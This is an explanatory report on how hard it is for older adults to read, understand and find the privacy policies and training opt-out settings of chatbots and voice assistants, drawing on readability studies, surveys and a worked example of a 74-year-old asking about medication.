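# Can older adults find and understand the privacy policies of AI systems?

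## What is an AI privacy policy, and what is an older user expected to do with it?

A privacy policy is a public document that states what personal data a company collects, why, how long it keeps the data, and what users can do about it. Websites have had such policies since the 1990s, and the makers of AI assistants have adopted the format. These assistants include chatbots such as ChatGPT, voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, and companion devices such as ElliQ, a voice-controlled robot with a screen, built to ease loneliness among older people. Companies often spread further details across help pages, product notices and settings screens.

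AI privacy policies rest on an arrangement that lawyers call notice and consent. The company gives notice by publishing its practices, and the user consents by pressing a button marked "agree" or "continue", or simply by using the service. The company then treats the user as having accepted the policy, whether or not they have read it. The system's appeal is that it leaves the decision to the individual, who can go elsewhere if they dislike the terms. Critics doubt that this is much of a choice. *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), calls the privacy policy a deeply flawed means of communication, because people struggle to read it and yet have to agree to it before they can use a chatbot.

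The privacy policy matters more when people in the United States ask a chatbot about their health. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, applies to doctors, pharmacies and insurers, but it does not cover what a person tells an ordinary consumer chatbot, as a privacy lawyer explained in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). The country has no general privacy law that covers it either. Apart from what some states require, the company sets its own rules and states them in its privacy policy.

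### One question about a new medicine

Suppose a 74-year-old woman in the United States, who has a free ChatGPT account, has just started a new blood pressure tablet. She types that she also takes a blood thinner, feels dizzy in the mornings, and has been halving the new tablets to save money, and that her husband has dementia and could not call for help if she fell. She ends by asking whether this is safe. Notice and consent assumes that, before she sends the message, she knows what will happen to it.

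OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, collects everything a user types or uploads, according to the "User Content" section of its *US privacy policy* (2026, version of 18 May). That includes her whole message, with the mention of her husband. OpenAI also collects account details, the type of device, the internet address and a rough location. Unless she opts out, it may use the message for model training, which means building or improving its AI models. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, lists a newer version, in force since 10 September, with the same default. The Stanford researchers examined six large US developers in 2025 and found that all six trained on users' chats by default.

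It is harder to work out whether staff might read her words. OpenAI mentions "monitoring any Content" to prevent fraud and misuse, and links to another page for more. Google is more direct about its chatbot, Gemini. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) states that human reviewers see some of the data, and asks users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. This is sound advice, but a woman who wants to ask about her tablets and dizzy spells cannot follow it without giving up her question.

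OpenAI keeps a conversation until the user deletes it, then removes it from its systems within 30 days. It may keep the text longer for legal, safety or security reasons, or if it has already separated the text from the user's account for model training. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period. But if its reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

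OpenAI may share her data with its service providers and affiliates, with government authorities in some circumstances, and with a buyer if the company changes hands. It also gives marketing partners what it describes as limited information. Because her account is free, OpenAI may personalise the advertisements she sees, subject to her settings. If she objects to any of this, she can switch off model training, delete the conversation or the account, or use Temporary Chat, which keeps conversations out of her history and out of training.

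To opt out, she has to know that the policy exists, open it, recognise that "Content" includes what she said about her tablets and her husband, follow a link to the instructions, and change the setting before returning to her question about dizziness. She has to repeat some of these steps whenever the company revises its terms.

The revisions can be material. ChatGPT users in the United States can connect their medical records through a feature called Health, and a separate notice then applies. When OpenAI announced the current version in July 2026, it promised not to train models on the connected records or on conversations that used them. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* (2026) still included that promise in early November. Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated 19 November, the promise covers only the records. Conversations that refer to them may now be used for training,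 depending on the user's settings. Someone who had read only the July announcement would now be wrong about how those conversations may be used. OpenAI says only that it "may" send an email or a notification about material changes.

### Why a conversation is not a form

A pharmacy's privacy policy can list what its web form collects, such as a name, a date of birth and a prescription number, because the pharmacy chose what to ask for. A chatbot has a single empty box, and users decide what to type in it, often while worried about something else. The chatbot company can therefore describe that information in advance only with a catch-all word.

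Even a harmless request can reveal a health problem. Jennifer King, who led the Stanford study, gives the example of someone who asks for dinner ideas and specifies low-sugar or heart-friendly recipes. The developer's systems could infer poor health, the user could then see advertisements for medicines, and the inference might eventually reach an insurer. King cites no recorded case of this, and OpenAI states in its policy that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about its users. Still, no one has to do anything wrong for the developer to receive the health information, because the recipe request contains it.

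Conversation also encourages people to share private matters. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (Larubbio, Grba and Freed, 2025) cites earlier design research in which older adults saw AI assistants as a place to bring up drug use, sex, isolation or dementia, subjects they may not want to discuss with a doctor or a relative.

Survey evidence on what people share with AI is mixed. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults of all ages in February and March. Of those who had used AI for health advice in the past year, 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results, although 77% of all adults were worried about the privacy of such information. Older people seem more guarded. AARP, the American membership organisation for people over 50, surveyed 1,031 adults aged 50 and over in February 2026. Among those who used AI, 41% had asked a health question,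 but only 11% had shared a personal health document and 4% had connected their records. The 11% figure would not include the woman with the new tablets, who shared no documents but disclosed two medicines, a symptom, a money problem and, without his consent, her husband's diagnosis.

### Where a notice can appear

A chatbot at least has a screen, so its maker can link to the privacy policy on the sign-up page, put a one-line privacy notice under the message box, or show a warning before the user uploads a file.

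A smart speaker often has no screen, so the policy is on a website or in a phone app, and the person who saw it may have been the son or daughter who set up the speaker. Recording can also begin without the user choosing to start it. Google warns that Gemini may switch on when it picks up a noise that resembles "Hey Google", and that if it responds, the company treats what it captured like any other request. Any notice before such a recording would have to be given long in advance.

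Some companion devices, such as ElliQ, start conversations themselves, so there is no obvious point at which the user "begins to use the service". If the device has a camera, the person who accepts the terms may not be the person on camera. *Attitudes, Privacy, and Adoption Barriers in the AgeTech Sector* (Wrigley, 2026) reports two US surveys from March 2026, one of 1,000 adults aged 55 and over and one of 1,005 people who care for older adults. Both groups read about a hypothetical AI companion with cameras that let a caregiver look in. Among caregivers, 43.9% were comfortable with it, compared with 28.5% of the older adults.

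The same surveys raise doubts about who is consenting. About 79% of the older adults rejected a caregiver consenting on their behalf, and 68.8% said they shared no passwords. Yet 65% of the caregivers held at least some of the older person's logins, and 20% held all of them. Wrigley treats this as a contradiction that breaks the chain of consent. That goes somewhat too far, because the two samples were separate. Many people of 55 or 68 have no caregiver and may be telling the truth about their passwords. But for older people who do have help, the caregivers' answers are the relevant ones, and a caregiver with every login can accept any policy without the older person seeing it.

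### Readable, understood, findable, plain

People who complain that privacy policies are "hard to read" may mean several different things, and researchers measure them in different ways.

Readability is how difficult a text is to read, and researchers usually estimate it with a formula based on the length of sentences and words. Comprehension is what a reader can correctly say or do after reading, and measuring it requires questions or tasks. A text can score well on readability and still be misunderstood. The phrase "HIPAA compliant" hardly affects a readability score, yet in AARP's February survey 34% of adults aged 50 and over believed that an AI tool's claim to be "HIPAA compliant" meant that regulations would keep their information confidential, which AARP counts as a mistake. By contrast, OpenAI's health notice contains a very long sentence that lists family history, conditions, medications,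 symptoms and health care services. That sentence would score poorly on a readability formula, but a 74-year-old who manages their own medications would probably understand all of it.

Findability is whether a person knows information exists and can reach it when needed. Google's statement that it keeps reviewed chats after a user deletes them is clear enough to anyone who sees it. But it appears in a list about retention, far down a long notice, and users need it when they are deleting a chat in the app.

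Plain language is the most demanding of these standards. It requires wording, structure and design that let the intended readers find what they need, understand it and use it. OpenAI says in its main policy that users can "easily choose" whether it trains on their content. That sentence is easy to understand, but it leaves out the setting's name and how to reach it, so readers can't act on it without following a link. The health notice does better because it gives the route, through Settings and then Data Controls.

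### How many older adults use AI assistants, and who they are

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, has the best current figures for the United States. Among adults aged 65 and over, 23% use chatbots, up from 12% in 2024. Among those aged 50 to 64, 42% do, up from 25%. The growth is approximate because Pew changed its question between the two surveys. In the older group, only 7% use a chatbot daily, and 11% have used one for medical advice. The woman with the new tablets is in a minority for her age, but she is not a rare case. Slightly more people her age (24%) have a smart speaker with AI features than use a chatbot.

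Other surveys produced very different numbers. AARP ran its annual technology survey online in September and October 2025, and the University of Michigan's *Older adults and AI* reports a national poll conducted in February 2025.

| Survey | Date | Age | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 65+ | Use AI chatbots | 23% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 50–64 | Use AI chatbots | 42% |
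| Wrigley | March 2026 | 55+ | Have used an AI chatbot | 42% |
| AARP | September–October 2025 | 50+ | Use AI of any kind | 30% |
| AARP | September–October 2025 | 50+ | Use a platform such as ChatGPT or Copilot | 19% |
| University of Michigan | February 2025 | 50+ | Have ever spoken or typed to an AI technology | 55% |

The oldest survey has the highest figure, mostly because of its wording. Michigan counted anyone who had ever spoken to an AI technology, including people who once asked a phone for the weather. Wrigley surveyed people online, so it missed those without internet access and probably overstates the share of users in the whole age group. In Pew's survey, 14% of those aged 65 and over were unsure whether they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results. A notice about AI is unlikely to reach someone who does not know that AI is involved.

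The phrase "older adult" covers as wide a range as the word "use". The surveys in the table set the threshold at 50, 55 or 65. Wrigley's respondents were born between 1933 and 1971, so the youngest were in their twenties when the web reached ordinary homes and the oldest were past 60. Their willingness to adopt technology for ageing dropped between the late fifties and the early sixties, levelled off through the late sixties and seventies, and dropped again from 80. Wrigley suggests that the youngest group had used more digital tools at work, which is plausible, but the survey did not test it. The number of devices a person already owned was the best predictor of acceptance, while income and education had no significant effect.

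Older adults also vary in confidence. In AARP's *Navigating the World of AI*, a 2026 survey of people aged 50 and over, 54% were confident that they could learn to use new tools. AgeTech Collaborative from AARP's *AI and Independence* (2026) draws on online diaries kept by 19 people aged 50 and over in May 2026 and interviews with 12 of them. It contrasts an active 58-year-old with an 82-year-old who depends on family for help. Both count as older adults in a survey that starts at 50, but the 58-year-old will probably encounter a privacy policy alone, on a phone, while a relative may well press "agree" for the 82-year-old.

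## How hard are AI privacy policies to read?

By the most common measure, a typical chatbot's privacy policy requires the reading level of someone near the end of an American college degree, and it takes about 15 minutes to read. Both figures are well supported, but the evidence that AI policies are harder to read than those of ordinary websites is weaker. A company can also score better on the reading-level measure by leaving information out.

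### The Flesch-Kincaid grade level

Many studies of privacy policies use the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, a formula from 1975 that estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs. It takes account of only two things, the length of the sentences and the number of syllables in the words:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Most pupils turn 14 in grade 8, grade 12 is the last year of high school, and grades 13 to 16 are the years of a college degree.

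The May 2026 version of OpenAI's US policy contains the sentence "We don't process sensitive data for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you," which has 13 words and 25 syllables. The first term is 0.39 × 13 = 5.07 and the second is 11.8 × (25 ÷ 13) = 22.69. Subtracting 15.59 from their sum gives a grade of 12.2, so someone who has just finished high school should be able to read it. If OpenAI wrote "traits" instead of "characteristics", the grade would drop to 8.5.

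Another sentence in the same policy lists the kinds of companies that receive personal data, from cloud services to payment processors. It has 61 words and 133 syllables, which gives a grade of 33.9. Grades above about 17 don't correspond to any real reader's years of schooling, but the score is still a fair sign that the sentence is too long.

The constants in the formula come from a regression on US Navy technical documents, according to *VESSI* (2026), a paper on AI video surveillance that uses the formula. Researchers usually calibrate such formulas by giving people a text and testing what they understood. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (Wagner, 2022) reports that the Flesch formulas are set to the level of a reader who answers 75% of the questions correctly. So even if the formula works perfectly, a high-school graduate may get a quarter of the questions about a grade 12 text wrong.

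### Chatbot policies from 2021 to 2025

Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) report the largest set of measurements in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*. They started with 19 developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and kept the 11 with wide international use and privacy documents in English. They used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to recover 74 versions of the main privacy policies of nine of these companies, up to August 2025. Of these versions, 22 are from OpenAI and only one is from ByteDance.

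The privacy policies had a mean length of 3,346 words and a median of 2,901. xAI, the maker of Grok, had the longest policies, at 5,646 words on average. The median reading grade level rose from 14.77 in 2023 to 15.66 in 2024 and 15.74 in the first eight months of 2025.

Tao and colleagues describe the policies as getting slightly more complex, and the figures don't support a much stronger claim. Nearly all of the rise came between 2023 and 2024, and it amounts to about two and a half extra words per sentence. The mix of companies changed from year to year, so some of the rise may reflect which companies published a policy each year. Alibaba's first policy in the collection, for example, dates from January 2025.

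These figures exclude the main privacy policies of two of the 11 companies, Google and Meta. Those policies cover everything the companies do, and Tao and colleagues feared that so much material unrelated to AI would distort the results. They collected the two companies' AI notices instead, but did not include them in the 74 versions. This is reasonable in a study of how AI developers write, but it is a serious gap for someone who wants to know what users have to read, because Gemini and Meta AI are among the best-known assistants.

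### Counting vague words

Tao and colleagues also measured vagueness, using a list of "obfuscating" adjectives and adverbs that Wagner had already applied to website policies. The list includes words such as "acceptable", "significant" and "mainly". Their software reduced each word to its stem, so that "acceptably" would match "acceptable", and counted the sentences that contained at least one word from the list. The share of such sentences fell from 81% in 2023 to 75% in 2025, but the number of vague words in an average policy grew to around 300 because the policies became longer.

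The method is crude because it counts a sentence with one hedge the same as a sentence with five, and a long sentence is more likely to contain a listed word than a short one. Cutting words to their stems can also create false matches. The algorithm that Tao and colleagues used reduces "generally" and "generate" to the same stem, so if "generally" is on the list, any sentence in an AI policy that mentions generated text would count as vague.

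The study's close reading of how the wording changed is more informative than a count of vague words. Mistral, a French developer, once claimed to use "best practices" to filter personal information out of its training data, and later changed the phrase to "good practices". OpenAI removed the word "may" from a statement about aggregating data in its European policy, which turned a possibility into a commitment, and then put the word back. A reader could easily miss either change, and neither makes much difference to the count.

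Tao and colleagues suggest that AI privacy policies are vague because AI systems behave unpredictably, the law differs between countries, and products change so fast that a precise statement may soon be false. They add that replacing a vague phrase with technical detail may make a policy more exact but harder to read.

### How long a policy takes to read

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average, and most read between 175 and 300. At those speeds, a chatbot privacy policy of average length takes most adults 11 to 19 minutes to read, and the average reader 14. xAI's policies would take 19 to 32 minutes.

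Readers over 60 are slower on average, so the woman with the new blood pressure tablets would probably need more than 14 minutes to read the policy before she could ask about her dizziness. Brysbaert found that longer words slow people down, and privacy policies contain many of them. *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which covers 13 user agreements, estimates that an adult needs 10 to 15 minutes to read a legal document of 2,000 words. At that pace, a chatbot policy of mean length would take 17 to 25 minutes. These estimates exclude the help pages and notices that a user may also have to open.

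### Are AI policies worse than other policies?

Tao and colleagues compare their results with software privacy policies from 2019, which had a mean length of 2,178 words and a median reading grade of 13.2. The AI policies are 53.6% longer and, by 2025, about two and a half grades harder. The researchers chose a date before chatbots became popular. Many ordinary apps have added AI features since 2022, so their policies are no longer examples of policies without AI. But with a baseline this old, the effect of AI cannot be separated from the general growth of privacy policies, and Tao and colleagues offer it only as a historical reference.

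Privacy policies in general have grown much longer. Wagner collected more than 50,000 policy texts from popular websites between 1996 and 2021. The average policy had 1,146 words in 2000, 2,159 in March 2011 and 4,191 in March 2021, with jumps when new privacy laws took effect in Europe and California. For March 2019, the date of the yardstick, Wagner's average was 3,599 words, far above the yardstick's 2,178. Wagner suggests that the averages differ because the newer sample had fewer obscure websites, whose policies tend to be shorter, and because more effort went into recovering the full text of each policy.

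*Privacy policy comparison reveals half have poor readability*, by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, covers 75 policies that Australians were likely to encounter in everyday life, including those of banks, airlines and pandemic check-in apps. CHOICE found that the policies averaged about 4,000 words.

| Policies | Date | Average length | Time at 238 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, the yardstick in Tao and colleagues | March 2019 | 2,178 words | 9 minutes |
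| Websites, Wagner | March 2019 | 3,599 words | 15 minutes |
| Websites, Wagner | March 2021 | 4,191 words | 18 minutes |
| Apps and websites, CHOICE | Early 2020s | About 4,000 words | 17 minutes |
| Chatbots, Tao and colleagues | 2021 to August 2025 | 3,346 words | 14 minutes |

Chatbot policies are longer than those in the first row, but about a fifth shorter than the 2021 website policies in Wagner's study. The chatbot and website policies are similarly vague. A word from the list appeared in 75% of sentences in the 2025 chatbot policies and 72% of sentences in Wagner's 2021 policies.

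The evidence that AI policies use harder language is somewhat stronger. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) gives a median grade of 14.07 for the policies of 50 popular mobile apps, which were collected more recently than the 2019 benchmark. The 2025 chatbot policies score about 1.7 grades higher. However, some of that gap could come from the software used to calculate the scores. Wagner tested several free readability programs and found that small differences in how they count words and sentences can change the scores significantly.

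The choice of formula matters even more. When Wagner applied two other formulas to the website policies of 2021, the median policy required 13.4 years of education by one and 16.7 by the other. The second formula is designed for a reader who understands everything, so it always gives higher grades. A claim that a policy needs "a college education" should therefore come with the name of the formula.

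Present evidence suggests that older adults will probably find a chatbot's privacy policy about as hard to read as an airline's. Privacy policies in general are hard to read. In Wagner's study, their average score fell from 37 in 2001 to 31 in 2021, about the level of the Harvard Law Review, on a 100-point scale where higher scores mean easier text. CHOICE scored 75 policies with the writing program Grammarly and found that 80% were below 50. A text needs a score of at least 60 to 70 for most people to understand it easily.

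### What measurements from 2026 add

Incogni's *Gen AI and LLM Data Privacy Ranking 2026* (2026) found that the privacy policies of all 13 AI platforms it covered required the reading level of a college graduate. It used data from 15 June to 6 July. Incogni is a privacy company, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

This result is less precise than it sounds. Incogni used the Dale-Chall formula, which counts the words that are missing from a list of about 3,000 familiar ones. Wagner notes that the versions found online use the 1948 list and ignore a 1995 update. The 1948 list doesn't include "email" or "website", so these versions would make any online service's policy look harder to read than it is.

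All 13 policies landed in the same band, so the formula couldn't distinguish between them. Incogni's researchers compared them by judging how each company presented the information and whether it had pages that explained the main points more simply. They rated OpenAI's policy the easiest to understand, largely because of its question-and-answer pages, although the formula still put the policy at a college-graduate reading level.

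Incogni also covers the companies missing from the earlier study. Google, Microsoft and Meta have broad policies that cover many products, so someone who uses only Gemini, Copilot or Meta AI has to work out which parts apply. Microsoft's policy was the longest that either Wagner or CHOICE found. CHOICE counted 14,861 words, about an hour of reading, while Wagner estimated 152 minutes. The two probably captured different amounts of text, perhaps because one included more of the linked or hidden sections.

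### A sentence that scores well and misleads

Suppose a company kept chats the way Google does and wrote in its policy, "You can delete your chats at any time." The sentence has eight words and ten syllables, so its reading grade is 2.3, and an eight-year-old could read it. It is true, but it leaves out the exception for chats that reviewers have seen, so a person who read only this sentence would assume that every deleted chat was gone.

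The company could correct the impression by adding "but we keep the ones our reviewers have seen for up to three years". The full sentence has 22 words, 26 syllables and a reading grade of 6.9. It is still easy to read, but it scores more than four grades worse than the sentence without the exception. A company that wanted only to lower its score would do better to leave the exception out.

The formula also does not account for word order, so "Time any at chats your delete can you" still gets a grade of 2.3.

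A readability formula also cannot detect a familiar word with an unfamiliar meaning. The words in "train our models" are short and common, but a reader who knows nothing about AI may not realise that the phrase refers to using their conversations. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, which covers the chatbot Claude, has a sentence with the same number of words as OpenAI's: "We will only use your personal data when the law allows us to." Its grade is 5.8, compared with 12.2 for OpenAI's. Yet OpenAI's sentence rules out a particular practice, while Anthropic's means little to anyone who does not already know the law. Anthropic's policy does then list the legal grounds the company relies on in Europe, with examples.

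Companies sometimes make their privacy policies less specific when they revise them. Tao and colleagues found that OpenAI replaced explicit references to the CCPA, California's privacy law, with "local law". The new wording is easier to read and lets one section cover several states, but Californians can no longer tell from it which law to look up.

Layout can change a readability score a lot. OpenAI's 61-word sentence about who receives personal data ends with a list of ten kinds of provider. If OpenAI put each kind on its own line, and the software treated each line as a sentence, the grade would fall from 33.9 to 12.3 with no change in wording. A list on separate lines is easier to follow, so the lower score is partly justified. But a program that ignored line breaks would show no improvement. The formula also doesn't measure small type, weak contrast or a missing table of contents.

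Readability formulas do not measure what a policy omits. Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What's on Your Mind?*, examined 25 Android apps for mental health and life coaching, including the AI companions Replika and Talkie. In 24 of them, they found at least one tracker, a piece of software that can pass data about users to another company, that the app's privacy policy did not name. Fourteen of the policies disclosed that outside AI companies process users' data, but only five named the companies. The others used general phrases such as "AI services". Someone who fully understood a policy with these gaps would still not know where their data went. The researchers warn against treating these omissions as proof of deliberate misconduct, since developers often reuse standard policy text or add other companies' software without checking what it does.

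CHOICE found that many of the shortest privacy policies it reviewed had worryingly little detail. Threema, a messaging app with no tracking or advertising, was an exception. Its policy needed only 348 words because it had less to disclose.

A bad score is therefore a reasonable warning that a policy will be hard work, while a good score proves very little.

### The cloze test

Researchers can find out whether particular people understand a text only by testing it on them. One simple way is the cloze test. Salminen, in *The Cloze Test in Practice*, describes the usual procedure, taken from Jakob Nielsen and Raluca Budiu's book *Mobile Usability*. The researcher replaces every sixth word with a blank, asks people to fill in the blanks, and calculates the percentage they get right. Synonyms and small spelling mistakes count as correct. If the average score is about 60% or more, that group can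 understand the text reasonably well.

The test gives a result for a specific group of readers, unlike a formula. People in their fifties and people in their eighties might score very differently on the same page of a chatbot policy, but the page's Flesch-Kincaid grade would be the same for both groups.

Salminen removed words from passages of the privacy policies of Duolingo, a language-learning app, and the social network X. Salminen argues that many of the missing words are easy to guess only for someone who already knows how privacy policies are usually put together. This is plausible, and it would matter for people who have read few of them. But Salminen reports no scores from readers and used ChatGPT to estimate the grade levels, so the passages show how the test works but do not measure how hard the policies are.

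One weakness of the test is that its difficulty depends on which words are removed. In OpenAI's sentence about inferring characteristics, the sixth and twelfth words are "for" and "about". Most fluent English speakers could fill those blanks from grammar alone, without knowing what "inferring characteristics" means. If each blank came one word earlier, the missing words would be "data" and "characteristics", which are much harder to guess. A fair test therefore needs a passage long enough for these differences to even out, or several versions with different words missing.

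Filling in blanks also shows only that a reader can follow the wording. If the sixth word were removed from "You can delete your chats at any time", almost everyone would fill in "at", but they could still believe that a deleted chat is always gone. To learn whether they believe this, a researcher would have to ask them what happens to a chat after they delete it.

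## Can an older user find the information?

Comprehension tests give people the text to read, but at home an older person has to find and open a privacy policy before it can help them, however clear it is.

Suppose the 74-year-old with the new blood pressure tablets wants to know whether anyone at OpenAI can read what she typed about her husband. She has to know that OpenAI publishes an answer, reach the document, recognise that it applies to her product and her account, and find the relevant lines. If she fails at any of these steps, she doesn't get her answer. Even if no step looked very hard and four out of five people managed each one, only about two in five would get to the end (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41).

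The 80% figure is invented, because the real rates for older users of AI assistants are unknown. The evidence on whether people know that the information exists comes from interviews with seven older users of voice assistants. The evidence on the other steps comes mostly from researchers who went through the documents themselves, and they are better at this than most users.

### Knowing that the information exists

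*Older Adults' Perceptions of Intelligent Voice Assistant Privacy* (Bonilla and Martin-Hammond, 2020) reports a pilot study of seven people aged 60 or over who had bought or used a voice assistant in the past year. Five had Amazon's Alexa and two had Google Home. In interviews of half an hour to an hour, all seven raised worries about privacy, but none knew that the companies had put privacy guides for these devices online.

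The seven participants had questions that such guides are supposed to answer. None fully knew how the companies used their data, whether the companies used it for advertising, or whether users could delete recordings. One woman had been unnerved when Alexa interrupted a conversation among four or five people and asked for a question to be repeated. Another participant wondered where the conversations picked up by the device went. A third eventually stopped using her assistant because she did not know enough to trust it. She did not know that there was a guide, though it might not have reassured her.

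Another participant, who was not used to the internet, had asked her daughter for help with the assistant. Her daughter told her to type her question into Google. This is sensible advice for someone who already has a question, but few people search for a privacy guide they have no reason to think exists.

When Bonilla and Martin-Hammond showed the participants the guides, all seven thought the guides might settle some of their concerns. But they also said they usually skim pages like these, or agree and move on, so not all of them would have read a guide even if they had known about it earlier.

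The study is too small to support a general claim that older adults don't know about privacy policies. Even if the seven participants had been a random sample, about a third of older users could know about the policies and the study could still find none who did. (If 35% knew, the chance of picking seven who did not would be 0.65⁷, or about 5%.) The study also had no younger group for comparison, so age may have had nothing to do with the result. The interviews took place before ChatGPT existed, and chatbot users at least see a link to the policy when they sign up. The pilot does show that people can worry about a device, use it for months, and never learn that its maker has published an explanation.

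### Reaching it

Someone who assumes that a chatbot company has published this information will probably start with its privacy policy. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) also started there in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, the paper behind the Stanford findings on model training. To learn what six US developers did with people's chats as of May 2025, they read each company's main policy and followed its links. Some of the documents were too general, so the researchers opened new accounts and gathered whatever the companies linked to during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. They collected 28 documents in total and acknowledge that they did not cover every sub-policy.

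Six of the 28 documents were OpenAI's: the main policy, a data processing addendum and four pages of frequently asked questions. A data processing addendum is normally a contract with business customers, so an ordinary user would have five documents to read, which is still a lot for someone who only wants to ask about dizziness. Someone who tries to read everything before opening an account may also miss documents that a company links to only inside the product.

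Neither Amazon's main privacy policy nor the one for its cloud business mentioned AI training. King and colleagues had to rely on a short notice in Amazon's Nova chatbot that the company might review and keep what users submitted in order to improve its services, including AI models.

In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything*, Christakis (2026), a law professor in Grenoble, compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek between 1 and 23 February. Christakis read their privacy policies, help pages and settings screens, and concluded that the details with the greatest practical effect are often outside the policy. The table compares some of the February findings with what OpenAI and Google state on their own help pages. "Keep Activity" is Google's name for the setting that saves a user's Gemini chats and allows Google to train on them.

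| Question | Service | February 2026 | Company's own page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is training on by default? | ChatGPT | Yes, on all consumer plans | Yes |
| Is training on by default? | Gemini | Generally, while Keep Activity is on | Yes, while Keep Activity is on |
| Can feedback override an opt-out? | ChatGPT | Yes, for the whole conversation | Yes, for the whole conversation |
| Can feedback override an opt-out? | Gemini | Yes | Yes, including the last 24 hours of chats |
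| Can people at the company or its contractors read chats? | ChatGPT | Yes, for safety, support and improvement | Yes, for reasons that include support, legal matters and, unless the user opts out, improvement |
| Can people at the company or its contractors read chats? | Gemini | Yes, for safety and improvement | Yes, and for safety even when Keep Activity is off |
| How long does the company keep temporary chats? | ChatGPT | About 30 days | Up to 30 days |
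| How long does the company keep chats that reviewers have seen? | Gemini | Up to three years | Up to three years |

Google's page dates from May 2026, and OpenAI's page on its data controls was in this form in November. The answers had not changed in substance since February, so someone who found them then would still have been right. OpenAI's help pages show only how recently the company updated them, such as "3 days ago", which doesn't help a returning reader see what has changed.

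The rule on feedback is probably the easiest to break by accident. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers. If the woman with the tablets has opted out of training but taps the thumbs-up because the answer about her dizziness was kind and clear, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including her husband's diagnosis. OpenAI explains this in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a page she has no reason to visit when she taps the button. Christakis found the same rule for Grok, where the exception appeared on a help page but not beside the opt-out.

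Christakis counts at least two companies with such a rule, but Gemini should be on the list too. If a user sends feedback while Keep Activity is off, Google collects up to 24 hours of their chats, including any files, and may use them to develop its AI.

Google's warning to Gemini users not to type anything confidential is in its privacy hub, a long help page that people can use Gemini for years without opening. Christakis quotes this warning when discussing human review, and is too generous in praising Gemini as the only one of the five services to give such a warning in the interface. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* contains a very similar warning, so the two companies differ less than the comparison suggests. An older user could easily miss both warnings.

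#### Six clicks to one setting

The setting that stops OpenAI from training on chats is not buried very deep. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, a signed-in user on the website has to:

1. bring up the menu for their account
2. choose "Settings"
3. go to "Data controls"
4. click on "Improve the model for everyone"
5. switch it off
6. confirm with "Done".

In the phone app it takes four taps: the sidebar, the profile icon, Data controls and the switch.

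The label is a bigger obstacle than the number of clicks. "Improve the model for everyone" does not mention privacy, training or chats, so a person scanning the menu for these words will miss it. Someone who does notice it may feel selfish turning it off, which is why King and colleagues object to the wording. OpenAI's separate privacy portal offers the same choice under the much plainer label "do not train on my content".

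A careful reader might start from the privacy policy, but that route is longer. OpenAI's policy links to a help article about training. Its help page on how it improves its models then refers readers to the data controls page for the steps. Each page is fairly short, but an older user who isn't comfortable with several open tabs may have trouble getting back to the conversation.

The switch also does not control everything. OpenAI has a separate control for training on what people share in voice mode, so someone who speaks to ChatGPT because typing is difficult has a second setting to find. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, and personalised advertisements each have their own control too. For people who use ChatGPT without signing in, the choice applies only to the browser in which they made it, so someone who turns off training on a laptop has to turn it off again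 on a tablet.

Gemini's setting is easier to reach, but using it has more drawbacks. On a computer, Google tells users to open "Settings & help" and then "Activity", where they can turn off Keep Activity. Gemini then stops saving new chats to the user's activity, and some connected apps stop working. A woman who wanted to check next week what Gemini had told her about her medication would have to write it down. Christakis considers this a poor trade-off and contrasts it with ChatGPT, which keeps the chat history when training is off. The difference may matter more to older people who use old chats to remember what they were told, although nobody in these studies asked them about this.

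In February, DeepSeek's policy mentioned a right to opt out of training, but Christakis could not find a clear description of where to do so.

### Recognising which document applies

A person who types "OpenAI privacy policy" into a search engine may get the wrong one. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, covers people in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, while a separate version with a different date covers everyone else. Each version links to the other at the top, which is good practice, but the reader still has to notice the link. A man in Manchester whose daughter in Boston emails him the American policy could read all of it without realising that it is the wrong one for him.

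The privacy documents that apply to Gemini depend on how a person uses it. Google applies its Gemini notice and its general privacy policy to people who are signed in, but only the general policy to people who are not. Someone with a Google account from work or a college course may have different terms. When Gemini passes certain tasks to the older Google Assistant, the Assistant's settings apply, and any outside service that the user connects to Gemini has its own policy.

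People can use Grok inside the social network X or on a separate website, and in February Christakis found that each had its own terms and controls. A user who opted out in X's settings changed the controls only for X.

Smart home devices have had this problem for longer. Heino, Rauti and Carlsson (2023), in *An assessment of privacy policies for smart home devices*, examined the policies for 20 popular products on sale in Finland, including a Google smart display, a Ring doorbell and several kitchen appliances. They looked up the app that controls each product and followed the link to its privacy policy. Most policies covered some mixture of the device, the app, the company's website and its "services", without making clear which passage applied to which. Ring named five outside services it uses for analytics or similar purposes, but a customer could not tell whether they collected data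 through the doorbell's app or only through the website. According to its own text, the policy for the app that controls a Siemens dishwasher covered the website.

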